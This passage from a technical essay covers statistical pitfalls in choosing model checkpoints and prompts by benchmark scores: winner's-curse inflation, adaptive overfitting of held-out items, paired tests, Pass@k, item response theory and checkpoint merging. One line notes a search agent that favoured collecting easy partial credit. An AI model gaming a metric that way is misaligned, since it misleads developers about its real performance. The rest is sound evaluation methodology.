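| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

Inflation was between 13 and 20 points with 16 items and between 1 and 5 with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy changed by −0.6 (standard error 0.7). An earlier three-seed experiment had shown a real loss of 5.4 points there, but the larger study didn't reproduce it. Most of the progress recorded in these loops was not real, which is different from the steady decline that fresh items can cause.

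The larger set produced significantly better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. A likely reason is that little improvement was available on GSM8K, where no method in the study gained more than 3.1 points. A run with 256 items also needed up to 20,480 evaluations of candidates, compared with up to 1,280 for a run with 16. Over whole runs, stricter rules for adopting a candidate didn't improve on the simple loop.

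A follow-up experiment better matches the situation of a developer who already has a good checkpoint. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. Over eight seeds with 16 items, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Four of the eight seeds were added after the first results were known, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

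### More items or more search

Hu and Tang also tested two prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with Qwen3.5-4B and five seeds. GEPA's pool of candidates grows as it runs, while MIPROv2 generates a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them. The table shows gains in points, with a budget of 1,000 single-item evaluations for GEPA and 24 trials on the full selection set for MIPROv2.

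| Optimizer and task | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When GEPA used 16 items to select prompts, its reported gain on TREC was twice the real gain, yet the prompts were about as good as those it found with 256 items. When the total number of evaluations is fixed, a smaller set leaves more of them for new candidates. After 1,000 evaluations, GEPA had found three candidates with 256 items. After 2,250, it had found 9 with 256 items and 91 with 16. At that point, its real gain on Banking77 was 0.8 points with 256 items and 3.7 with 16, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).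 On TREC, the real gains were nearly equal.

MIPROv2 evaluated the same proposed instructions with both set sizes, so the smaller set did not let it search any further. On TREC, the larger set nearly doubled MIPROv2's real gain and did better with all five seeds. A small selection set can therefore be reasonable if the saved evaluations are used to test useful new candidates, but its scores will then be a poor measure of how much the model has improved.

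GEPA's results also show that the winner's curse formula for a single choice can underestimate the overstatement when selection is repeated in a loop. On TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points after 2,250 evaluations, but the actual overstatement was 26.5 points. GEPA builds new prompts from ones that have already done well on the selection items, so luck can accumulate before the final choice.

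### How scores leak information about the items

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case of such accumulation. In this case, a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are random, so nobody can expect to score above 50%. If someone submits 400 random answer sheets and sees each score, the best will score about 52% by luck.

Now they keep only the sheets that scored above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines each sheet's slight agreement with the answer key, so the new sheet will score about 57%, although it would still get 50% on any other questions. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n items, this method can inflate a score in proportion to √(k/n). Choosing the best of k sheets prepared in advance inflates it only in proportion to √(log k / n), which grows far more slowly as k increases.

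An analyst can also overfit a held-out set without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The held-out accuracy was too high because the held-out set had been used to choose the attributes.

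Repeated selection does more damage when the feedback can reveal more about the items. Dwork and colleagues bound this damage by counting the possible histories of feedback. If there are few, we can list every candidate the search might have produced and require scores on the item set to be accurate for all of them at once.

In Hu and Tang's pre-registered loops, each round had five possible outcomes (one of four candidates won, or none did), so 20 rounds had 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible histories. With 256 items, we can be 95% confident from this argument that no score is wrong by more than about 26 points. The average inflation in the study was only 1 to 5 points, so this bound is of little use for predicting what a typical loop will do. With 10,000 items, the bound would be about 4 points.

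### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times while learning very little about it. The analyst has free access to the training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm computes its average score on both sets.
2. The algorithm compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise.
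3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the held-out score with more random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means replacing any single held-out item would hardly change the probabilities of the algorithm's answers. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about individual items to tailor a model to them. In the simulation with meaningless attributes, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out set. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

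A fine-tuned language model may score much higher on its training examples than on new ones, and comparing those two scores would soon exhaust Thresholdout's budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first score need not come from the training examples. A developer could take it from the selection set and use Thresholdout to protect a second set. The algorithm would then spend its budget only when a checkpoint's selection score was seriously misleading.

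Most evaluations have too few held-out items for the formal guarantee to apply. With 100 checkpoints and a budget of ten corrections, the theorem requires about 55 million items to keep scores within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The simulation worked with far fewer because it set the parameters below what the proof requires. A developer who does the same is relying on experience, without the theorem's guarantee.

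### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt had a narrower aim, to keep the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition accurate. Participants need to know their best result so far, but not the exact score of every failed attempt. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. It scores a new submission on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the participant's published best by more than a set margin, the algorithm rounds it and publishes it as the new best.
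3. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

The version with a fixed margin limits the number of improvements. With a margin of 5 points, for example, a score can climb from 0% to 100% in at most about 20 steps. This greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of published scores, even after thousands of submissions. With k submissions and n test items, the guaranteed error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n, whereas the error of a leaderboard that publishes every score can be proportional to √(k/n).

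The margin is hard to choose in advance, so a second version uses one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, calculated item by item, as its margin. With 200 items and 20% disagreement, that margin is about 3.2 points. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version kept the bias small, while the ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every batch of submissions.

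Hardt (2017) later added randomness to the algorithm in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, so that halving the guaranteed error takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight times as many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when participants have several accounts, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem could arise if several training runs shared one selection set and each kept its own best score.

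A keep-if-better loop is close to a Ladder with a margin of zero. If a developer uses the scores only to decide whether each candidate clearly beats the incumbent, little information from them reaches the next candidate. The Ladder limits how much the scores can guide the search, but it doesn't remove ordinary selection luck. With 16 items, the winner's published score could still be far too high.

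### Why real benchmarks may hold up better

The Ladder may also explain why competition rankings can stay reliable despite heavy reuse of the same items. Blum and Hardt examined a machine-learning contest on the site Kaggle in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to predict the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and a private one used another 8,400. The leading submissions did slightly better on the private items, by an amount that random splits of the data could easily produce. If the teams had overfitted the public items, those submissions should have done worse on the private ones. Recomputing the leaderboards with the Ladder hardly changed the top ten.

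This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The average team made only nine submissions, the public set was large, and the best submissions failed on many of the same items, which reduced the differences chance could produce between their scores. The contest had one submission for every two public items, whereas GEPA's longer runs with 16 items had more than five candidates per item. Blum and Hardt mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about scores that dropped from the public to the private leaderboard, so this contest may not be typical.

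Choosing a winner by its score on a benchmark's items can inflate that score, even when the benchmark is well known. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts and programs for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that the winner's score could overstate performance, and that reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The number of items a search uses and how closely it follows their scores matter more than the benchmark's reputation.

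### From instructions to weights

The theory of leakage applies to checkpoints as well as prompts, because it makes no assumption about how a candidate produces its answers. Leakage depends on whether scores affect later candidates. If a developer trains a model once, saves 31 checkpoints and scores them all at the end, the scores can't influence training, and only the ordinary winner's curse remains. If the developer uses those scores to adjust the learning rate and trains again, information about the selection items enters the second run. PBT does this automatically, many times in one run.

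Evolution strategies more closely resemble the majority-vote attack, because they combine many small changes according to their scores. This finds real improvements efficiently, but if every round uses the same items, it also accumulates changes that suit only those items. Drawing a new random subset of a large pool for each round would slow that accumulation.

It is harder to predict how large drift and lock-in would be for checkpoints, since Hu and Tang changed only instructions. Drift depends on how many candidates are harmful. Random changes to weights are often harmful, as Dailey and colleagues found when all 30 offspring scored below their parent for long stretches. Ordinary training improves the model on average for much of a run, so drift should matter mainly once progress has stalled.

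Lock-in depends on whether candidates inherit the incumbent's luck. A checkpoint from 25 steps later will give many of the same answers, including the lucky ones, so it may beat the incumbent's inflated score much more easily than a rewritten instruction would. The inflated score could then pass from one incumbent to the next, and the loop would lose some of its accidental protection against harmful changes. A developer can check this by scoring a few incumbents and their candidates on a second set of items. If both groups' scores drop by about the same amount from the first set to the second, the candidates have inherited the luck.

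## Making scores less noisy at the same cost

Developers usually can't afford to evaluate every checkpoint on ten times as many items, but they can often get a less noisy comparison from the evaluations they already run. Some methods for doing this also change what the score measures.

### Comparing checkpoints item by item

The cheapest improvement is a paired comparison, in which both checkpoints answer the same items and the developer compares them item by item. On each item, the difference is +1 if only the first checkpoint is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if they agree. In the long run, these differences average d, the true gap between the checkpoints. Their squares average q, the share of items on which the checkpoints disagree. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

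variance of the paired difference = (q − d²) / n.

Suppose two checkpoints give deterministic answers to the same 200 items, disagree on 10% of them and are nearly equal in merit. Comparing them item by item gives a standard error of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points, for the difference. If each checkpoint had answered its own 200 items at an accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and reducing it to 2.2 would take 1,000 items per checkpoint. To pair the results, the developer only needs to keep the result for every item instead of the total. If the items share sources, the clustered formula still applies, using the paired differences instead of the results.

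Pairing cancels the noise that the two checkpoints share, but it doesn't make either score more accurate. Each checkpoint's own error bar still includes that shared noise, so a chart with one error bar per checkpoint can hide a clear difference.

Wang worked out how much pairing reduces noise on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of language models with accuracy near 50%. "Averaged" means that each model answers each problem many times.

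| Analysis | Standard error of the difference, points | Smallest significant difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one response | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Two models with 50% accuracy would then disagree on about 25% of the items, half as many as two unrelated models would.

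Checkpoints from one run should agree more often than that, but random sampling of responses limits how far q can fall. A checkpoint scored twice will disagree with itself on a share 2W of the items, where W is the response noise, so a W of 0.10 means disagreement on 20% of the items. Pairing removes most of the item noise but none of the response noise, which affects how a developer should spend the rest of the budget.

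### More items or more responses

Suppose a developer can afford T responses from each checkpoint and collects k responses to each item. The number of items is then T/k, and the variance of a score, (B + W/k)/n, becomes

(kB + W) / T.

This is smallest when k = 1, so new items always reduce the noise at least as much as repeated responses do. The size of the advantage depends on B, the item noise. With B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, a score from 200 items with four responses each has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 1.8 points for 800 items with one response each.

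In a paired comparison, the item noise is D, the variance across items of the difference between the two solve rates. The same items are hard for two similar checkpoints, so D can be much smaller than B. If both checkpoints have the same response noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is (D + 2W/k)/n. The table assumes D = 0.01.

| Items × responses | Standard error of one score, points | Standard error of a paired difference, points |
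|---|---|---|
| 800 × 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 200 × 4 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 × 16 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 200 × 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

For estimating the paired difference, 200 items with four responses each are almost as good as 800 items with one response each. Sampling more responses per item is therefore the better choice when the pool of items is fixed or when writing and checking a new item costs much more than running an old one. With only 200 items, going from one response to four cuts the standard error of the paired difference from 3.2 to 1.7 points, but that of a single score only from 3.5 to 3.0.

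Wang's measurements suggest that small values of D are common. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the item noise between two different models was typically less than half the response noise, measured as standard errors. When two training runs that began from the same checkpoint were compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the item noise was only about a sixth of the response noise. Averaging 36 responses per task would cut the standard error of that comparison to about a quarter.

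Averaging responses introduces no bias if each user will receive one sampled response. But Wang warns that an average can mislead when the final product combines several responses, for example by majority vote, or when training has changed how varied the responses are. Suppose one checkpoint is right 60% of the time on every item, while another is always right on 65% of the items and always wrong on the rest. The second has the higher average, but under a majority vote over many responses it will stay at 65% while the first approaches 100%.

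### Extracting more from each response

A right-or-wrong grade gives at most one bit of information, even when the checkpoint works on the task for an hour. A finer-grained metric is meant to use more of what the evaluation produced.

The simplest case is a multiple-choice item that the checkpoint answers without writing out any reasoning. The program can read off the probability of the correct option instead of sampling an answer. This probability equals the solve rate at a temperature of one, so using it removes all the response noise and adds no bias if the developer cares about performance at that temperature.

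For longer answers, *Signal and Noise* tests a measure called bits per byte. The evaluation gives the model the correct answer, takes the negative log of the probability the model assigns to it, and divides by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. The table compares this measure with each benchmark's usual score. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and agreement is the share of pairs of training collections that rank in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with the larger ones.

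| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Agreement, usual score | Agreement, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
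| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Agreement rose on 90% of the benchmarks. The largest gains came on mathematics and programming, where such small models solve almost nothing, so the usual score had little to measure. A developer choosing among checkpoints that already solve half the problems would probably benefit less. Agreement also uses the same metric for both sizes of model, so the results show that bits per byte ranks small and large models consistently, but not that it predicts which large model will solve more problems.

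The bias comes from judging a checkpoint by one reference answer. A checkpoint that solves problems correctly in its own style may assign the reference wording a low probability. Confidence can also distort the measure. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on data with many wrong labels and found that the loss, which is also based on the probability of the correct answer, could get worse while accuracy improved. The networks had become overconfident, so their mistakes raised the loss more. Dividing the networks' raw outputs by a constant fitted on validation data largely restored the agreement between the two measures.

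Partial credit is another finer-grained metric. A program that passes eight of ten tests might score 0.8. This is less noisy than all-or-nothing grading, but it favours checkpoints that collect the easy credit, as Verma's search agent did.

### Counting any success in several attempts

MaP, Wang and colleagues' method for tracking models during pre-training, uses a different metric, Pass@k, on mathematics and programming tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. They tested Pass@k by using Kendall's τ to measure how consistently scores rose during training. Kendall's τ is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one, and about 0 if the order is random.

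On GSM8K, τ was 0.548 with one greedy answer per problem, 0.498 with the average of 16 sampled answers and 0.719 with Pass@16. On the other three tasks, τ was higher with both alternatives than with the greedy answer, and highest with Pass@16. On MBPP, for example, it was 0.608, 0.724 and 0.809, in the same order. Part of the improvement over greedy decoding therefore comes from collecting more responses.

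Wang and colleagues also trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. With greedy answers, half of the 66 pairs changed order after fine-tuning, so the first ranking predicted the later order no better than chance. With Pass@16, only 15 pairs (22.7%) changed order. This is more persuasive than a smooth curve because it tests a prediction, though 12 models are a small sample.

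Pass@k can be noisier than an average of the same responses. With 16 responses to one item, pass@k has lower variance only if the solve rate is above about 24%. At a solve rate of 5%, its variance is about 80 times that of the average. On easier items, pass@k varies little because nearly every checkpoint gets full marks, which also hides differences between checkpoints.

Pass@k can also rank the worse checkpoint higher. A checkpoint with a 20% chance of solving each item on any attempt has a Pass@16 of 97%, while one that always solves half the items and never solves the rest has 50%. Users who receive a single answer would be much better off with the second. The problem is worse on multiple-choice tests, where random guesses among four options succeed at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, τ fell from 0.910 with the standard method to 0.304 with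 Pass@4. MaP therefore keeps the standard method for multiple choice.

### Dropping noisy subtasks

Many benchmarks average the results of separate subtasks, and some subtasks add more noise than information. *Signal and Noise* ranks subtasks by their signal-to-noise ratio and adds them one at a time, starting with the highest. Using only 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU raised the agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. Using only six subtasks of AutoBencher, the large set of machine-written questions, raised it by 5 points.

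Some of the discarded subtasks may be faulty. An earlier check of MMLU found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and 10 of them were among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is only weak evidence that a low ratio indicates bad questions.

Dropping subtasks changes what the benchmark measures. If the noisy subject is medicine and users will ask medical questions, removing it makes the score more precise but less relevant. The choice of subtasks also relies on noisy measurements, so a developer should choose them with one group of models and check the benefit with another. The choice can also become outdated as models get larger. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, had a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters and 1.95 for models with 32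 billion.

### Choosing items to suit the checkpoint

An item that every candidate solves, or that none does, reveals nothing about which is better. Adaptive testing avoids wasting responses on such items by choosing them according to how the checkpoint has done so far. It relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed for human exams. In the version that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the probability of a right answer is

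P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the checkpoint's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The value of an item for estimating θ is its Fisher information,

I = a² P(1 − P).

An item with a 50% chance of success carries about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item with a 95% chance. Doubling the discrimination at the same chance of success quadruples the information. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

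Before testing any checkpoints, Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b for every item from the published results of 102 language models. The test then follows a loop:

1. The program picks the unused item with the highest information at the current estimate of ability.
2. The checkpoint answers it.
3. The program updates the estimate, which rises after a right answer and falls after a wrong one.
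4. The loop stops after a set number of items, or once the standard error is small enough.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same loop for safety benchmarks.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. They measured how much the results fluctuated by adding up the sizes of all the changes between successive checkpoints and dividing by the net change over the run. A value of 20 means the curve's total movement up and down was about 20 times its net change.

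| Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, adaptive choice cut the noise in the scores by about two thirds, mostly because of how it chose the items rather than because it measured ability instead of accuracy. The ability scale helped more in predicting a model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 100 random items, replacing accuracy with ability cut the average error from 16.9 ranks to 10.6, and choosing the items adaptively cut it further to 8.7. Adaptive choice also avoided mislabelled questions, because strong models don't do reliably better on them. A test of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions with random choice and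 0.01 with adaptive choice.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust item response theory. Wang cites earlier work in which it performed poorly, and argues that a few questions can't give a reliable signal when responses vary a lot. Hofmann and colleagues confirm that some earlier methods, which used the theory to pick one fixed subset of questions for all models, made scores fluctuate more. One such subset of 100 items scored 30.5 on their measure of this fluctuation, compared with 19.8 for random items. They attribute the failure to the fixed subset. Their results support this, but five of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the results do little to address Wang's concern about long sampled responses.

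Adaptive testing becomes biased when the item estimates don't fit the checkpoint. Fine-tuning on mathematics might make certain "hard" items easy without improving anything else, and the test would then overestimate the checkpoint's general ability. A checkpoint stronger than all 102 models quickly reaches items that none of them solved, and there is no way to rank those items by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

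Checkpoints of different ability answer different items, so the developer loses some of the benefit of pairing. If the program keeps choosing the same few informative items, repeated checkpoint selection can overfit those items sooner than it would a large random set.

### Correcting a cheap grader

Sometimes the expensive part of an evaluation is grading. An expert may need ten minutes to judge a response that the checkpoint wrote in one, while a language model can grade thousands of responses cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The developer has the cheap grader mark a large set of responses and has the expert mark a small random sample from the same kind of items, which the cheap grader marks too. The estimate is

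average cheap grade on the large set + average of (expert grade − cheap grade) on the small sample.

The second term estimates the cheap grader's bias and removes it. If the large set has N responses and the small sample has m separate ones, then

variance = (variance of a cheap grade) / N + (variance of expert grade − cheap grade) / m.

Suppose a checkpoint's true merit is 50% and an expert has marked 200 responses, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The cheap grader has marked another 2,000. It disagrees with the expert on 10% of responses and scores 6 points too high overall, so its average is centred on 56%, with a standard error of only 1.1 points. The corrected estimate is centred on 50% and has a standard error of 2.5 points. The developer would need about 410 expert grades to match that without the cheap grader.

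The variance of the correction follows the paired-difference formula, with two graders in place of two checkpoints. The method therefore works well only if the graders usually agree. If they disagreed on 30% of responses, the standard error would be 4.0 points, which is larger than it would be without the cheap grader. Giving the cheap grades less weight in both terms largely prevents this.

The correction is unbiased only if the expert grades a random sample. If the developer sends the expert only the doubtful cases, the correction will describe those cases instead of the whole set. Each checkpoint also needs its own expert sample, because a cheap grader may treat two checkpoints differently, for example by rewarding the longer answers of one of them. With 16 candidates, 200 expert grades each adds up to 3,200. If the cheap grader's bias is the same for all candidates, it cancels in a paired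 comparison and the developer can skip the correction, but checking that the bias is the same takes some expert grading.

### Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints

A developer who has scored every checkpoint in a run can average each score with those of its neighbours without collecting more responses. If the neighbours have nearly the same solve rates, averaging the scores of five checkpoints reduces response noise about as much as collecting five responses per item. It also reduces noise from the random movement of the weights, but not item noise.

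In Wang's comparison of the two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Wang measured item noise at a sixth of response noise. With that ratio, the formula predicts about 3.6, so the reduction in response noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

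*Signal and Noise* also tests this remedy, with smaller gains. Averaging the scores of each model's last few checkpoints raised the agreement between 60-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-task average. The researchers report that averaging helped on all but two tasks, but their results show agreement falling by 0.1 to 0.9 points on five tasks when they averaged the scores of both sizes. These comparisons used bits per byte, which had already removed much of the noise. Averaging also helped predict the final ranking of partly trained models at almost every point in training.

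Averaging scores across checkpoints can give a biased estimate of one checkpoint's merit, because the average describes a stretch of training. If merit rises by half a point between checkpoints, the average of the latest five is one point too low for the newest. Averaging also hides a checkpoint that really is better than its neighbours. The method suits a comparison of two recipes, but a developer choosing one checkpoint can use it only to find a good stretch of the run and still has to decide which weights to keep.

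### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, also called merging, produces a new model that has to be evaluated itself, because a network's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. Five checkpoints that each score 60% could produce a merged model that scores 63% or 55%.

MaP combines checkpoint merging with Pass@k. At each evaluation, it averages the weights of the last few checkpoints and scores the merged model, while training continues from the latest unmerged checkpoint. Wang and colleagues treat each checkpoint's weights as an ideal model's weights plus random noise. If the noise were independent between checkpoints, averaging N of them would divide its variance by N. But successive checkpoints are related, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

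Merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, where τ fell from 0.248 to 0.200. τ rose from 0.237 to 0.745 on the reading test RACE, but only from 0.332 to 0.343 on GSM8K. Merging more checkpoints didn't always help. On CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, τ was 0.700 with four checkpoints but 0.254 with twelve.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average τ on four mathematics and programming tasks was 0.652 for single checkpoints with greedy answers. Merging five checkpoints raised it to 0.733, using Pass@16 raised it to 0.722, and using both raised it to 0.808. Using both also gave the highest average for the two smaller models, but not the highest τ on every task. On one mathematics test, the 4-billion-parameter model had a τ of 0.617 with both and 0.663 with single checkpoints.

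A higher τ doesn't prove that the measurements became more accurate. Successive merged models share most of their checkpoints, so their scores will be similar even if both scores are wrong. τ is also high for any curve that keeps rising, so a real decline in ability would look like instability.

More seriously for selection, a merged model's score may not indicate which unmerged checkpoint is best. Ranjan and colleagues had earlier shown that averaging can reverse the order of the candidates. They compared stopping training where the single checkpoint does best on validation data with stopping where the average of all checkpoints so far does best, using the average as the final model in both cases. The table gives the share of test images that the resulting models misclassified.

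| Training data | No averaging | Averaged, stop chosen by single checkpoints | Averaged, stop chosen by averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong labels | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong labels | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |
| Satellite pictures of land use | 43.20% | 42.69% | 39.92% |

With correct labels, the two methods did equally well. With 40% wrong labels, single checkpoints got worse between about epoch 5 and epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), while the averaged model kept improving. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the networks keep learning useful patterns from the correct labels while they memorize the wrong ones. A network's predictions change about twice as often from one epoch to the next on wrongly labelled pictures as on correctly labelled ones, so averaging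 cancels more of what it learned from the wrong labels. Averaging could also reverse the ranking of training recipes. On the satellite pictures, a constant learning rate produced the worst single networks and the best averaged ones.

The evidence on language models is thinner. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a set of conversations eight times, and the results varied a lot between runs. Between the second and third epochs, the single checkpoints got worse on MMLU while the averaged models improved. The researchers then averaged the weights within each run and combined the predictions of all eight runs. Choosing the stopping point by this combined result improved MMLU more than 1.5 times as much as choosing it by single checkpoints.

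Developers who plan to release a merged model should therefore merge first and choose among the merged models. If they plan to release a single checkpoint instead, they should score that checkpoint itself before accepting it, even if they used the scores of merged models to find it. Trying several merging windows adds candidates, which makes the winner's curse worse.

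## Deciding whether one checkpoint beats another

After comparing two checkpoints item by item, a developer needs a rule for deciding whether to replace the incumbent with the candidate. An item is a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, adopts the candidate whenever wins outnumber losses, even by one.

If the two checkpoints are equally good, each is equally likely to score higher. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, gives the chance of greedily accepting an identical candidate as half the probability that the scores aren't tied. With 200 items and disagreement on 20% of them, that chance is about 47%.

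### McNemar's test

McNemar's test ignores the items on which the checkpoints agree, because those can't show which is better. If the checkpoints are equally good, each remaining item is like a fair coin flip between a win and a loss. With w wins and l losses,

p = probability of at least w heads in w + l fair coin flips.

The developer accepts the candidate if p is below a chosen level, usually 5%. Eight wins and no losses give p = 0.4%, while five wins and three losses give 36%. At the 5% level, the shortest record that passes is five wins and no losses.

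In the 200-item example, the checkpoints disagree on about 40 items, and the candidate needs at least 26 wins to 14 losses, a measured gain of 6 points. The table compares the two rules for a single candidate on fresh items, counting ties as rejections.

| True merit of the candidate | Accepted by greedy rule | Accepted by McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points worse | 24% | 1% |
| Equal | 47% | 4% |
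| 3 points better | 81% | 21% |
| 6 points better | 97% | 57% |

The test almost never accepts the worse candidate, but it rejects most candidates that are 3 points better. The developer can improve both error rates only by reducing the noise.

With thousands of items, the test can detect gains too small to matter. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter condition. The lower confidence bound on the gain must exceed the smallest gain that would make the change worthwhile, and the lower bound on the change in each protected measure must rule out a loss larger than a set limit.

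### Testing the best of several candidates

The 5% error rate applies to one candidate that the developer chose before seeing any results on the items. Usually the developer scores K candidates and tests the top scorer, which is the one most likely to have been lucky. Suppose all the candidates are as good as the incumbent and disagree with one another as often as they do with it. A test with a true error rate of 5% then accepts the best of four about 14% of the time and the best of 16 about 31% of the time. Hu and Tang add that reusing the items from round to round makes the nominal 5% rate invalid.

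The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 16 candidates, each test's p-value must be below about 0.3%. On 40 disagreements, that requires at least 30 wins, and the chance of accepting a candidate that is 3 points better falls from 21% to about 2%. A loop that runs for many rounds must also divide the 5% among the rounds.

In practice, such strict rules can miss real improvements. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several acceptance rules for agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, memory and workflow around a fixed language model). Two of the rules limited the chance of making even one false acceptance in a whole run. Over 30 runs of 30 rounds each, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates. Other rules yielded improvements of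 10 to 35 points in the same settings.

Another way to handle K candidates is select-then-confirm. The developer chooses the top scorer on one half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, K no longer affects the error rate. But a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent will still score higher on the second half almost half the time. To get a 5% error rate, the developer can run McNemar's test on the second half. With 100 items in each half, a chosen candidate that is 3 points better has about a 9% chance of passing that test.

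*Masked Erosion* analyses a related rule that accepts a candidate if its score rises on at least one half and falls on neither. A candidate identical to the incumbent passes at most a third of the time. All these figures assume fresh items in each round. If a loop reuses the same two halves, each new incumbent has already won on both.

### Asking how good candidates usually are

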